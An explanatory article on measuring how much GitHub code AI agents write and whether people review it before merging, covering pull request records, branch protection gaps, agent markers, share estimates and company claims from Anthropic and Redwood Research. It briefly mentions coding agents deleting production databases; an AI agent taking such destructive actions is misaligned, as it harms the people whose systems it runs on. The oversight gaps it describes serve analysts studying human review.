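# AI-authored pull requests and code merged without human review

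## How code gets merged and what a pull request records

A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, submitted so that others can check it before it joins the main version. Developers call accepting the change a merge. Most open-source projects and many companies handle pull requests on GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site that hosts code and records who did what to it. For most of the site's history, people wrote the changes and other people read them. AI coding agents now write a large share of new code. They take a task in plain language, edit the files, run commands and submit the result. It is harder to establish whether people still read what they merge, because GitHub's log is meant for coordinating a team's work and contains very little about whether anyone read the code or how carefully.

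A project's files are stored in a repository. The repository has a main branch, which is usually the version users get, and any number of side branches where people can work without changing the main one. Each saved step on a branch is a commit. The software computes an identifying code from each commit's contents, so a changed version gets a new code. A pull request's head commit is the latest commit on its branch.

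### One change, from task to main branch

The example below is invented, but its steps follow GitHub's documentation for its own agent, Copilot. Ana, a developer, gives Copilot a task. Ben, her colleague, has write access to the repository, which requires one approval before a merge.

| Time | What happens | Account that acts | What GitHub stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:04 | Copilot creates a branch, commits a first version and opens a draft pull request | Copilot's bot account | Opening account (`user`), `created_at`, draft flag, head commit |
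| 09:30 | Copilot finishes version `a11` and asks Ana for a review | Copilot's bot account | Head commit `a11`; Ana's name under `requested_reviewers` |
| 09:35 | Ana lets the automated tests run | Ana | Test results for `a11` |
| 09:50 | Ana marks the pull request as ready and asks Ben to review it | Ana | Draft flag off; Ben's name under `requested_reviewers` |
| 10:05 | Ben approves | Ben | A review: account, state `APPROVED`, `commit_id` `a11`, `submitted_at` |
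| 10:12 | Ana asks Copilot for one more fix | Ana | A comment with account and time |
| 10:20 | Copilot adds the fix | Copilot's bot account | Head commit is now `b22` |
| 10:31 | The tests pass again and Ana merges | Ana | `merged_by`, `merged_at`, `merge_commit_sha` |

A bot account belongs to a piece of software. GitHub records the name and account type of whoever opened a pull request, so this one is easy to recognise as an agent's. If Ana had run an agent on her own laptop and submitted its work herself, GitHub would have recorded her name and the type "User". A draft pull request is marked as unfinished, and GitHub will not merge it until someone removes the mark. Copilot's pull requests always start as drafts, according to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks*.

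The tests run next. These are programs that run the changed code and check whether it still behaves as it should. Ana had to start them by hand because GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor, whose code might otherwise reach the project's access tokens and secrets. Administrators have been able to turn off this requirement since March 2026, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026). The button that starts the tests is labelled "Approve and run workflows", but it approves only the test run, so anyone reading the data could mistake the click for approval of the code. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* asks people to inspect the changes before they click, but the tests will run even if they don't. A passed check may not mean that the tests succeeded either, because under the rules in GitHub's *About protected branches*, a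 required check counts as met if its status is successful, skipped or neutral.

According to GitHub's *About pull request reviews*, anyone with read access can review a pull request by commenting, approving or requesting changes. On a public project, that means more or less anyone with an account. Only approvals from people with write permission count toward a required number of approvals, so the data can include approvals from outsiders that had no effect on the merge. The `author_association` field, which records the reviewer's relation to the project, helps identify them.

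For each review, GitHub stores the account, the state, the text, the submission time and the commit that the review refers to. *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews*, GitHub's manual for programs that read or write reviews, gives the full list. Text is required for a comment or a request for changes but optional for an approval, so a reviewer can approve with one click. Nobody can delete a submitted review, but its text can still be edited. The submission time is the only time recorded, and no field shows when the reviewer started reading or which files they opened. A program with the right access token can also submit an approval, including an agent acting through a person's account.

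Comments in a pull request's general conversation are listed separately from reviews. The sample pull request in GitHub's manual has ten general comments and none on particular lines of code, so someone counting comments would miss all ten if they fetched only reviews.

The problem in the example begins at 10:20. Ben approved `a11`, but Ana merged `b22`. A simple count of approved merges would include this pull request, even though no one is recorded as approving the final version. An analyst can catch such cases by comparing the review's `commit_id` with the head commit, but not by comparing it with `merge_commit_sha`. If Ana "squashes" the branch, combining its commits into a single new one on the main branch, `merge_commit_sha` holds the identifier of the new commit, which did not exist when Ben approved. Before a merge, the same field identifies a temporary commit that GitHub makes to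 test whether the branches can be merged, so a value there does not show that a merge took place, whereas a date in `merged_at` does.

Ana decided to merge at 10:31, and the merge happened in the same minute. On other projects, the decision can come hours before the merge. GitHub offers automatic merging, which someone turns on in advance so that the pull request merges once it meets all the conditions. Busy projects may use a merge queue, which tests each pull request together with those ahead of it and then merges it automatically. In both cases, `merged_at` gives the time of the merge, not of the earlier decision.

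### What branch protection enforces

Ben's approval was required only because an administrator had turned on that rule. GitHub's branch protection rules block a merge until set conditions are met, such as one approval and passing tests, and administrators turn on each condition separately. If Ana's repository had been set to dismiss stale approvals, Copilot's push at 10:20 would have cancelled Ben's approval, and someone would have had to approve the pull request again. A milder option requires the latest push to be approved by someone other than the person who made it. GitHub describes this option as a compromise for pull requests with many reviewers, and recommends dismissing stale approvals where a team worries that someone might slip new content into an approved change.

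The rules have documented gaps. By default, they do not apply to administrators, who can merge without any approval. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* describes a reviewer's "Request changes" as "purely informational" unless a rule gives it force. A project can also require that every change arrive as a pull request without requiring any review, an option that GitHub's *Require pull requests without requiring reviews* (2021) introduced for teams that wanted only the tracking and the tests. Self-merging, where the account that opened a pull request also merges it, is then allowed, and a project with a single developer can hardly work any other way. Knowing that a repository uses branch protection therefore tells a reader almost nothing about review unless they also know which conditions are on and whom they apply to.

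GitHub does not let authors approve their own pull requests, and it applies a similar rule to Copilot. If Ana assigned Copilot the task, her approval does not count toward the required number, and a second person has to approve. The documentation states this only for Copilot. When another company's bot opens a pull request, the bot is the author, so the ban on self-approval does not by itself prevent the person who assigned the task from approving the result. The Copilot rule also has no effect where no approval is required, and in that case Ana could have merged Copilot's work alone.

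Since September 2026, the required approval does not have to come from a person either. Copilot also reviews code, using the bot account `copilot-pull-request-reviewer[bot]`, and GitHub says a review usually takes less than 30 seconds. By default, Copilot leaves a comment, which does not count as a required approval. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a setting that lets Copilot submit an approval that counts. The setting is in public preview and is off unless an administrator turns it on. Administrators can limit it to certain file paths, and a new commit cancels Copilot's approval "just like a human reviewer's". GitHub's help page on required reviews still gives the outdated rule that Copilot's reviews never count. A merge that met a one-approval rule may therefore not have been approved by a person, and the only way to tell is to check which account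 approved it.

### Who wrote it, who examined it, who accepted it

People discussing AI and code review often conflate who wrote a change, who examined it, and who decided to accept it. In the example, Copilot wrote the change, Ben examined the version before last, and Ana accepted it. The record shows authorship in the opening account and the commits, examination in the list of reviews and comments, and acceptance in `merged_by`. To verify a headline such as "AI code merged without review", an analyst has to check all three.

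Each of those fields names an account, which is only a clue to who, or what, did the work. Suppose two developers each have an agent write a change on their own machine, then open the pull request under their own name and merge it a minute later. One spent an hour reading the code line by line before opening the pull request, while the other never looked at it. GitHub records both pull requests as opened and merged by the same person, with no reviews. An analyst who relies on the opening account will wrongly classify both changes as human-written, and one who relies on the empty review list will classify both as unexamined, even though the first developer read the code.

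Researchers who work with this data warn that it may not show whether a person reviewed the code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) note that agents such as Devin, OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code can open pull requests on behalf of users. Their paper, *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, studies cases where one agent contributes code and the same or another agent reviews it. They call this "closed-loop" review, but say the term does not mean people were absent, since their data contain only the AI's side of the reviewing and a person may have reviewed the same pull request. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), which compares how people review agents' pull requests and other people's, notes that maintainers, the people who run a project, may inspect a change without leaving a comment.

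The record can also suggest a review that didn't happen, since Ben's account could show an approval even if he read nothing. The data directly support only claims about recorded human review, meaning a review or comment from an account that appears to be a person's and is not the author's. Ana's comment at 10:12, for example, meets this definition because Copilot is the author, even though she only gave the agent another instruction.

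### Why the count matters

Organisations can let AI decide whether to accept code, and few other decisions leave such a detailed public record. Merges are therefore a useful test of a wider argument about how fast people will give up control to AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue one side in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its large economic effects to take decades because products, habits and whole organisations have to change first. Two of their predictions are relevant to merging. They expect AI to spread slowly through tasks where mistakes have grave consequences, and they expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, with a growing part of human work consisting of controlling AI. They rely partly on regulation to keep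 control with people, but mainly on commercial incentives, because they think poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using.

A rising share of unreviewed merges would not by itself count against that view, because the two authors never expected people to check everything. They regard having a person approve each of an AI's actions as an extreme form of oversight. In most settings, they think, it either turns the person into a rubber stamp or loses out to a less safe competitor. They put more trust in audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and changes that are easy to undo. By their standard, a company that merges code unread is still in control if it tests the code heavily, monitors it in use and can reverse it within minutes. A high share of approved merges would also be poor evidence that people are in control, since rubber-stamping is one of the two outcomes they predict.

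The count would be evidence against them in a narrower case, where unreviewed merges spread quickly through code whose failure does serious harm, such as payment systems or medical devices, no other safeguard replaced review, and the firms doing it did not suffer for it. Pull request records can show only how quickly unreviewed merges are spreading. GitHub has no field for how much harm a change could do, so a merge into a hobby website adds as much to a raw count as a merge into a bank's ledger.

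The later article *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, published by AI as Normal Technology in June 2026, makes a claim about current practice that merge data could more easily contradict. It accepts that software engineers adopted AI exceptionally fast. It divides their work into deciding what to build, executing it, and delivering it, and argues that AI has compressed only execution, because people still have to verify what they deliver and answer for it. If teams routinely merged important agent-written code that nobody had verified, people would be doing less of the delivery work than the article describes. The article treats the known disasters, such as agents deleting production databases, as "man bites dog" stories that get attention because they are rare, but it does not claim to have measured how rare they are. It says that being able to detect a rise in poorly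 supervised use of AI for high-stakes tasks "remains one of the most critical data gaps we have today".

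## Finding the pull requests that AI agents wrote

GitHub has no field that records whether an AI wrote a change, so counts of agent-authored pull requests rely on markers that agents leave: a bot account, a branch name, a label or a line of added text. The basic method is to search for each agent's markers, combine the results and check a sample by hand. The resulting count is a minimum because much agent work carries no marker, and it is hard to judge how far the true number lies above it.

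### Search queries for the main agents

In GitHub's search, the filter `is:pr` limits the results to pull requests, `author:` to those from one account, `head:` to those whose branch name starts with given text, and `label:` to those with a given label. `in:body` searches for words in the description.

The queries below draw on three sources. *aavetis/PRarena* (2025), by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, lists four of them with counts for 1 October 2025. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) uses a similar set to build AIDev, a dataset that many academic studies of agents rely on. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) lists markers for about thirty agents, with approximate match counts for 20 October 2025.

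| Agent | Search query | Matches, October 2025 | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | `is:pr head:codex/` | 2.1 million | Robbes and colleagues |
| OpenAI Codex | `is:pr in:body "chatgpt.com" label:codex` | 1.9 million | Willison |
| GitHub Copilot | `is:pr author:copilot-swe-agent[bot]` | 247,000 | Willison |
| GitHub Copilot | `is:pr head:copilot/` | 338,000 | Robbes and colleagues |
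| Claude Code | `is:pr in:body "Generated with Claude Code"` | 146,000 | Willison |
| Claude Code | `is:pr head:claude/` | 20,700 | Robbes and colleagues |
| Cursor | `is:pr head:cursor/` | 209,000 | Robbes and colleagues |
| Devin | `is:pr head:devin/` | 49,800 | Robbes and colleagues |
| Google Jules | `is:pr author:google-labs-jules[bot]` | 35,400 | Willison |

For Devin, Li and colleagues searched by account instead, with `author:devin-ai-integration[bot]`, and for Claude Code they searched for the phrase "Co-Authored-By: Claude".

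The choice of marker can greatly change how many pull requests a search finds. Searching for Claude Code's line of text found seven times as many as searching for its branch name. Account names are the safest marker, since only the vendor controls the account. Branch names and text can produce false matches. For example, a developer fixing a database cursor might name the branch `cursor/fix`. To avoid these, Li and colleagues started each search at about the agent's launch date, and for Copilot they also checked the account name.

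Matching on text is also unreliable because some agents quote each other. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb therefore accepted as evidence only exact strings that an agent is known to produce, such as the full co-author line with Anthropic's email address, and accounts that a vendor unambiguously controls. With these rules, they found 2,830,284 agent-authored pull requests.

### From search results to a share

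Before searching, an analyst should decide which repositories and dates to cover and whether to count pull requests when they open or when they merge. The same choices must apply to the count of all pull requests, which is the denominator.

Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, found that GitHub cut off its listing at 20,000 entries for 31 repositories, and recovered the rest by searching one date range at a time. Across 4,088 repositories, the number collected was 0.30% below GitHub's own search count, within the study's limit of 1%.

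A pull request's branch, label and text can all mark it as an agent's work, so each pull request should be listed only once, by repository and number. A table by Robbes and colleagues adds 2.1 million matches for Codex branches to 2.3 million for Codex labels, and the total of 4.4 million presumably counts most of the pull requests twice. That total is fine as a rough sign of popularity, but it is useless as the numerator when calculating a proportion.

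Someone then has to read a sample of the matches to check for false ones. These seem uncommon when the markers are well chosen. According to Amplifying's *Methodology*, the adoption study *Agentic Much?* (Robbes and colleagues, 2026) searched 128,018 established projects for 196 markers, and a manual check found that between 0.25% and 2% of matches were wrong, depending on the type of marker.

Suppose a company's repositories received 1,200 pull requests in September. The queries return 90 for Copilot, 210 for Claude Code, 60 for Codex and 30 for Cursor, a total of 390, but 15 appear in two lists, which leaves 375. A reviewer reads 100 of these at random and finds four that no agent wrote, so the best estimate of the number written by agents is 96% of 375, or 360. That is 30% of all pull requests. The 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 1.6% to 9.8%, so the share could be anywhere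 from 28% to 31%. If 150 of the 1,200 came from ordinary bots that update dependencies, and the analyst leaves them out of the denominator, the same 360 pull requests make up 34%. Either percentage is legitimate, but only if the analyst states which denominator it uses.

Reading the pull requests that the queries matched can reveal false matches, but not the agent work that the queries missed. Finding that work requires reading pull requests without a marker, which often doesn't show whether an agent wrote them. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, but the contributor said that AI had only completed lines of code, and the record doesn't show who was right.

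### Public trackers and datasets

Albert Avetisian's PRarena repeats its searches every three hours and charts how many pull requests each agent has opened and how many have been merged. It does not count other pull requests, so it cannot show what share agents wrote. In October 2025 it also left out Claude Code. Robbes and colleagues had found Claude Code to be the most widely adopted agent, but opening pull requests had become part of its workflow only at the end of September 2025. Willison, who had started a similar project before finding PRarena, included Claude Code and warned that his figure was "dramatically" too low.

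AIDev is a fixed collection of pull requests for researchers. Its first version held 456,535, up to 22 June 2025. The version described in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) runs to 1 August 2025 and holds 932,791, from 116,211 repositories and five agents. Reviews, comments and commits are available only for a subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. A later release extends to March 2026. The version matters when quoting results from AIDev, because the mix of agents changes over time. Codex supplied 90% of the first version, whereas Claude Code accounted for 78% of the marked pull requests that Amplifying counted in October 2026. Much of what researchers have learned about "agents" from AIDev is therefore about Codex in the summer of 2025.

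Amplifying publishes a running index of coding agents' output on public GitHub. It calculates its headline share by repeatedly taking the 1,000 most recent public pull requests, classifying each by its marker and pooling seven days of samples. It also counts marked pull requests per day, week and month. These counts are exact for agents with their own bot account or workflow, such as Copilot, Devin and Jules. They are estimates for Claude Code and other agents identified by text, and Amplifying says estimates in the millions can swing by 30% to 40% between runs. Amplifying keeps its exact queries private, so outsiders cannot repeat the count.

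*Rise of the Overnight Agents* (Gupta, 2026) analysed pull requests that Greptile, the AI code review company Daksh Gupta co-founded, had reviewed for its customers. Greptile has a commercial interest in finding that agents write more and more code. Fewer than 1% of the pull requests came from a bot account, but in March 2026 nearly 20% had a co-author line from Claude or another agent, and 32,000 came from branches beginning with `codex/`. Gupta combined these markers and called the result "end-to-end" AI-generated code, but the markers don't show that the agent worked alone. A co-author line looks the same whether the developer wrote one prompt or spent hours correcting the agent.

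Greptile is also inconsistent about its denominator. Gupta's monthly table gives 0.86% and 27.6% as shares of merged pull requests, while Greptile's *Agent leaderboard* (2026) gives the same figures as shares of opened ones. Since agents' merge rates differ, the two labels are unlikely to both be correct.

### The share since February 2025

| Period | Agent-marked share | Denominator | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
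| February 2025 | 0.86% | Pull requests that Greptile reviewed | Gupta |
| November 2025 | 9.73% | Same | Gupta |
| April 2026 | 27.6% | Same | Gupta |
| May 2026 | 20.9% | Public pull requests in Python repositories | Amplifying |
| August 2026 | 19.4% | Public pull requests in 32 languages | Amplifying |
| Week to 27 September 2026 | 32.5% | Samples of the newest public pull requests | Amplifying |
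| October 2026 | 30.1% | Public pull requests in 32 languages | Amplifying |
| Week to 31 October 2026 | 21% | Samples of the newest public pull requests | Amplifying |

Greptile's series rises from under 1% to more than a quarter in fourteen months. Amplifying's lower figure of 21% half a year later doesn't necessarily mean that the trend reversed, because the two sources sample different code. Greptile's customers had already chosen to let an AI read their code, and were probably quicker than most to let one write it. Amplifying samples from everything that arrives on public GitHub and excludes private repositories. The two sources also differed when their dates were only a month apart, with Amplifying's figure for Python in May 2026 seven points below Greptile's overall figure for April.

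Agents' measured share of pull requests also depends on whether the denominator includes ordinary bots. One such bot, the dependency updater Dependabot, opened 403,000 pull requests in the 30 days to 10 March 2026, more than four times as many as Copilot, according to *The State of Coding AI on GitHub* (Tianzhou, 2026). LogicStar's dashboard *Agents in the Wild*, which classifies every public pull request since 15 May 2025, gives undated totals of 20.9 million from people, 13.7 million from ordinary bots and 2.9 million from agents. Agents' share is therefore 7.7% with the bots in the denominator and 12.2% without them. Both figures are too low, because LogicStar found only 17,009 pull requests from Claude Code, about an eighth of the number Willison had already found by October 2025 with a single search for a line of text.

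Amplifying's own figures also disagree with each other. Its sampled share fell from 32.5% to 21% in five weeks. Part of that drop may be real, since its weekly count of Claude Code pull requests fell by 16% in the week to 25 October. But the monthly count put the share at 30.1% in October, up from 19.4% in August, with Claude Code at 23.5% and Codex at 4.4%. On 31 October, Amplifying's *Agent Trends* put Claude Code alone at 19.8% of public pull requests, which would leave only 1.2 percentage points for all other agents if the total were 21%. The sampled share and the counts were measured differently and cover different periods. The safest statement for October 2026 is that between a fifth and a third of new public pull requests carried an agent marker. The monthly count is the better single figure because it covers the whole month, though most of it rests on estimates.

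The volume has grown even faster than the share. An August snapshot of Amplifying's *Agent Trends* showed 514,000 Claude Code pull requests a week, and by late October there were 1.6 million.

An overall share of a fifth or a third doesn't mean that a typical project gets that share of its pull requests from agents. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports that the median repository in one study had one or two agentic pull requests in three months. Repositories with one to five contributors averaged 50.2, because a few of them used agents very heavily. A few such projects can change the overall share even if nothing changes elsewhere, so a study should also report the share for the median repository, or at least separate small projects from large ones.

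### Agent work without a marker

Searches miss the most agent work when the agent uses the developer's own account. Claude Code does this, as *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) explains, so AIDev can recognise its work only by the text it adds. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found 850,157 Claude Code commits by combining several markers, but only 28,154 (3.3% of that total) by searching for its bot account alone. It also found that searching only pull requests misses 79% of the projects where commits reveal Claude Code, while searching only commits misses nearly all of the projects that use Codex. Agents' share of pull requests is therefore a poor guide to their share of code. Twelve of the 34 agents that Amplifying tracks, including Windsurf and Gemini CLI, leave no public marker that it can detect.

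Developers can also remove the marker. Claude Code lets them replace its co-author line with any text, and Cursor lets them turn its line off. *Agentic Much?* describes developers who wrote long instructions telling Claude Code not to sign its commits, and others who set up an automatic job to strip the labels that Codex adds. Vendors also change the settings. Horikawa and colleagues note that Visual Studio Code, a code editor, changed its default for naming Copilot as co-author in three consecutive releases.

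Such a change can look like a change in use. Amplifying's *Who Owns The Agents* reports that the marker it used to find Codex pull requests stopped appearing in November 2025, and that its Codex figures were too low as a result. To anyone relying on that marker alone, one of the most active agents on GitHub would have seemed to fall out of use. Amplifying now estimates Codex's output from the pull requests that its cloud service opens, which leaves out work done with the command-line version. Greptile's data for March 2026 include 32,000 pull requests from `codex/` branches, so the branch name, at least, was still in use. Tracking two markers for each agent and plotting the ratio between them can help distinguish a lost marker from a fall in use. If use falls, both markers should decline together, but if a vendor drops one, the ratio changes sharply.

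Agent-written pull requests that go undetected also end up in the human group that researchers use for comparison. AIDev includes 6,618 pull requests presumed to be human-written, and Ghaleb found that at least 5% of them openly name an agent. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* searched the same sample for bot accounts labeled as human and for words such as "Copilot" or "Claude" in the descriptions, checked every match by hand, and removed 1,044 pull requests, about 16% of the sample. Its figure is higher partly because it counts all automated accounts, not only coding agents. Neither method can find a pull request whose author deleted the marker.

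Software could in principle recognise agents by their style. Ghaleb's detector separated agents' pull requests from people's quite well, scoring 0.89 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, but the test used equal numbers of agent and human pull requests. Horikawa and colleagues hid all the markers and tested detectors on individual commits in the proportions in which they occur, with agents responsible for 5.9% of them. Given one agent commit and one human commit, the best detector rated the agent's as more likely to be an agent's 86% of the time. But when it had to pick out the agent commits, at most a third of its picks were correct. When people outnumber agents sixteen to one, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more wrong picks than right ones. Some of those false alarms may be agent work, since the "human" label means only that no marker was found.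 These detectors can suggest which commits to inspect, but they can't give a reliable count, so they cannot replace the markers.

### How a weak marker distorts the share

Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, examined 786 merged pull requests at a fintech startup, with access to saved transcripts of the agents' sessions, which outside researchers lack. Manji associated 657 of them (84%) with agents, but only 229 of those carried a marker. The other 428 came from the technical lead's account. Transcripts survived for 342 of these and confirmed that an agent had opened 330. An outsider relying on markers would have attributed only 29% of the company's pull requests to agents.

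Here the markers caught about a third of the agent work. If the true share is *s* and the markers catch a fraction *r* of it, the measured share is *r* × *s*, assuming no false matches. The rest of the agent work stays among the unmarked pull requests, where it makes up *s*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *rs*). With a catch rate of one third:

| True agent share | Measured share | Agent work among unmarked pull requests |
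|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5% | 11% |
| 30% | 10% | 22% |
| 60% | 20% | 50% |
| 90% | 30% | 86% |

The last column matters for comparing agents with people. Suppose agents wrote 60% of the pull requests, and 40% of agents' pull requests have some fault, compared with 20% of people's. Half of the unmarked group is then agent work, so its fault rate is 30%, and the measured gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 10. As agents' true share rises, the "human" group becomes mostly agent work, and the comparison becomes nearly meaningless.

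The measured share of pull requests written by agents shows the correct trend only if the catch rate, the fraction of those pull requests that is detected, stays steady. The catch rate changes whenever a vendor alters a default or developers switch tools. If it rises from one third to two thirds while agents' true share stays at 30%, the measured share doubles from 10% to 20% even though agent use hasn't changed.

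The catch rate also differs between people on the same team. At Manji's startup, the lead ran many agent sessions in parallel and opened 487 pull requests, of which 59 (12%) had a marker. The two engineers' accounts opened 236, of which 170 (72%) had one. Nearly all of the lead's pull requests came from agents too, so someone ranking the accounts by markers would wrongly conclude that the engineers relied on agents far more than the lead did.

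Nobody has measured the catch rate for GitHub as a whole, so an analyst can't reliably correct a measured share by dividing it by that rate. Applying the startup's rate of 35% to Amplifying's 21% would imply that agents write 60% of public pull requests, but a three-person engineering team whose lead delegated almost everything to Claude Code does not represent GitHub well. An organisation with session logs can measure its own rate, as Manji did. Without such logs, an analyst can only report the marked share as a minimum.

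## Checking company claims about how much code AI writes

Most commercial code sits in private repositories, where outsiders can't search for agent markers. The public learns about it mainly from the companies, whose executives and engineers have been quoting percentages of AI-written code since 2024. These percentages are hard to compare because companies have no agreed definition of "code" or of "written by AI". For example, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports two figures for Anthropic. Boris Cherny, who heads the company's coding agent, Claude Code, said that AI writes "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, while a spokesperson said 70% to 90%. Both people could be answering honestly but using different definitions.

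### Six questions to ask

1. Does the percentage count lines, commits or pull requests? An agent that writes a few very large changes will have a much bigger share of the lines than of the pull requests.
2. Does it cover everything that AI wrote, or only what someone merged? Developers discard some of what an AI produces, and many scripts run once and never reach the main branch.
3. Does it cover production code, which runs the products that customers use, or also experiments and internal tools? And does it describe the whole company or one team?
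4. How did the company decide that AI wrote a given line? It might use logs of agents' sessions, markers in commits, or developers' own guesses. Logs are the best of these, but someone still has to decide who wrote a line that an agent drafted and a person then changed.
5. Who counted? A remark on social media deserves less trust than a published count with a stated method, and a company that sells coding tools gains from a high number.
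6. Does the company state who reviewed the code? If AI wrote 80% of it, people may have read every line or none.

The answers can change AI's reported share, as an invented example shows. A company merges 1,000 lines in a week and attributes 800 of them to AI. Another 100 are boilerplate (repetitive code that an ordinary program generates from a template), and developers typed the last 100 by hand. AI's share of all merged lines is 80%. If the company excludes the boilerplate because nobody would have typed it anyway, the share rises to 800 of 900, or 89%.

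Suppose the lines arrived in ten pull requests. AI wrote all of the code in four large ones, and one contained only the boilerplate. People typed the code in the other five but asked an AI for advice on three of them. Developers also used 500 lines of throwaway scripts that week, of which AI wrote 490.

| What the company counts | Calculation | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| All merged lines | 800 / 1,000 | 80% |
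| Merged lines without boilerplate | 800 / 900 | 89% |
| Merged lines without boilerplate, plus scripts | 1,290 / 1,400 | 92% |
| Pull requests that AI wrote | 4 / 10 | 40% |
| Pull requests that AI wrote or helped with | 7 / 10 | 70% |

A company could announce 92% to impress investors or 40% to calm nervous customers without making up either figure.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic has given the most detail about what its number means. According to its essay *When AI builds itself*, about how AI is speeding up AI development, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025.

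The company's leaders had been publicly estimating 90% or more. Anthropic explains in a footnote that their estimate includes scripts and experimental code, whereas the 80% figure covers only lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude. The table applies the six questions to both figures and to the spokesperson's range.

| Question | Leaders: "90% or more" | Spokesperson, January 2026: 70–90% | Measured, May 2026: over 80% |
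|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Not stated | Not stated | Lines |
| Written or merged | Written, including code that nobody merged | Not stated | Merged |
| Which code | Includes scripts and experiments | Company-wide, type not stated | Production |
| Attribution | Not stated | Not stated | An internal attribution system with known gaps |
| Who counted | Leaders' own estimate | Not stated | Anthropic, from internal data |
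| Review | Not stated | Not stated | No share given for human review |

The January range and the May figure are compatible, but readers can't tell from them whether the share rose in between. The range spans 20 percentage points, so the share could have grown a good deal within it, and nobody outside the company knows whether the spokesperson was counting merged lines.

Anthropic calls the May figure conservative for two reasons. Its attribution system misses some of Claude's work, and the unattributed lines also include auto-generated code that no person typed. The second reason, the boilerplate problem from the example, could explain the whole gap. If auto-generated code made up 11% of merged lines, excluding it would raise an 80% share to 90%. But Anthropic doesn't give the size of either effect, so outsiders can't check whether "90% or more" would hold for production code.

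Both of those reasons make the figure too low. The footnote doesn't cover choices that could make it too high. If Claude solves a problem in 60 lines where a person would have used 40, the extra 20 lines raise Claude's share. Anthropic concedes elsewhere in the essay that lines measure quantity over quality, though in a discussion of how much each engineer produces. It also doesn't explain how it counts a line that Claude wrote and an engineer then corrected, or one that an engineer dictated almost word for word. There could be many such lines at a company where most people work through Claude all day.

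The essay describes some of the review process but doesn't give the percentage of changes that a person read. It says that engineers direct and review Claude's work, and that an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they can merge. It also says that human review has become a bottleneck as the volume of code has grown. Readers therefore can't conclude from the 80% figure that "no human checked" that share of Anthropic's code, or that an engineer examined all of it.

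A careful writer could write, "By its own count, Anthropic attributed more than 80% of the lines it merged to production to Claude as of May 2026, with auto-generated code included in the total." This is clumsier than "AI writes 90% of Anthropic's code", but readers can compare a later figure with it.

### Redwood Research's objection to the 90% claim

Before Anthropic published its count, the main challenge to its leaders' numbers came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later, he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true on many teams, but "not uniformly".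 News articles then reported that AI was writing 90% of Anthropic's code.

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argues that the prediction had not come true. Redwood believed a minority of teams had reached about 90%, but that the share of merged lines across the company was "more like 50%". The share would be closer to 90% if the count included any code that was at all useful, such as single-use scripts, but Redwood thought most people who hear such a claim think of merged code.

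Redwood's 50% is also an estimate, based partly on Amodei's public words and partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, which nobody else can check. Redwood's critique of the wording is stronger. Amodei's first answer and the correction that followed can't both describe the company as a whole, and journalists left out the correction. Redwood put little of the blame on them, pointing out that Amodei had an incentive to suggest that the prediction had come true and had let the stronger version stand. Amodei had been just as imprecise in September 2025, when he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. The spokesperson gave nearly the same range four months later, even though the true share was presumably rising.

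The count from May 2026 supports Redwood on the main point. If AI had written 90% of merged lines in October 2025, the share would have had to stall or fall for Anthropic to report only "more than 80%" seven months later. That is hard to believe, because the company's models kept improving and its engineers kept giving them more work. The only other explanations are that "more than 80%" was a very cautious description of 90%, or that the October claim used a different measure, as Redwood had complained. In its footnote, Anthropic also makes almost the same distinction as Redwood did between merged code and a wider total that includes scripts.

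The later count does not confirm the 50%. A straight line from about 3% in February 2025 to 80% in May 2026 gives 44% in October 2025, close to Redwood's number, but nothing shows that the growth was steady. Despite the critique, Amodei's forecast was off by only some months if it is read charitably, as a claim about Anthropic alone. Redwood expected the 90% threshold to be reached 9 to 15 months after the original prediction, between December 2025 and June 2026. By month 14, Anthropic was above 80%, and possibly above 90% if auto-generated code is left out.

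Redwood had asked Anthropic to publish the figure somewhere more official, such as a system card (the safety document that accompanies a new model), and to specify how it measured the share and what it included. The May essay partly meets this request. It gives the unit and scope and notes gaps, but it omits the attribution method. It is also an essay arguing that AI is accelerating AI development, a claim that a high figure supports.

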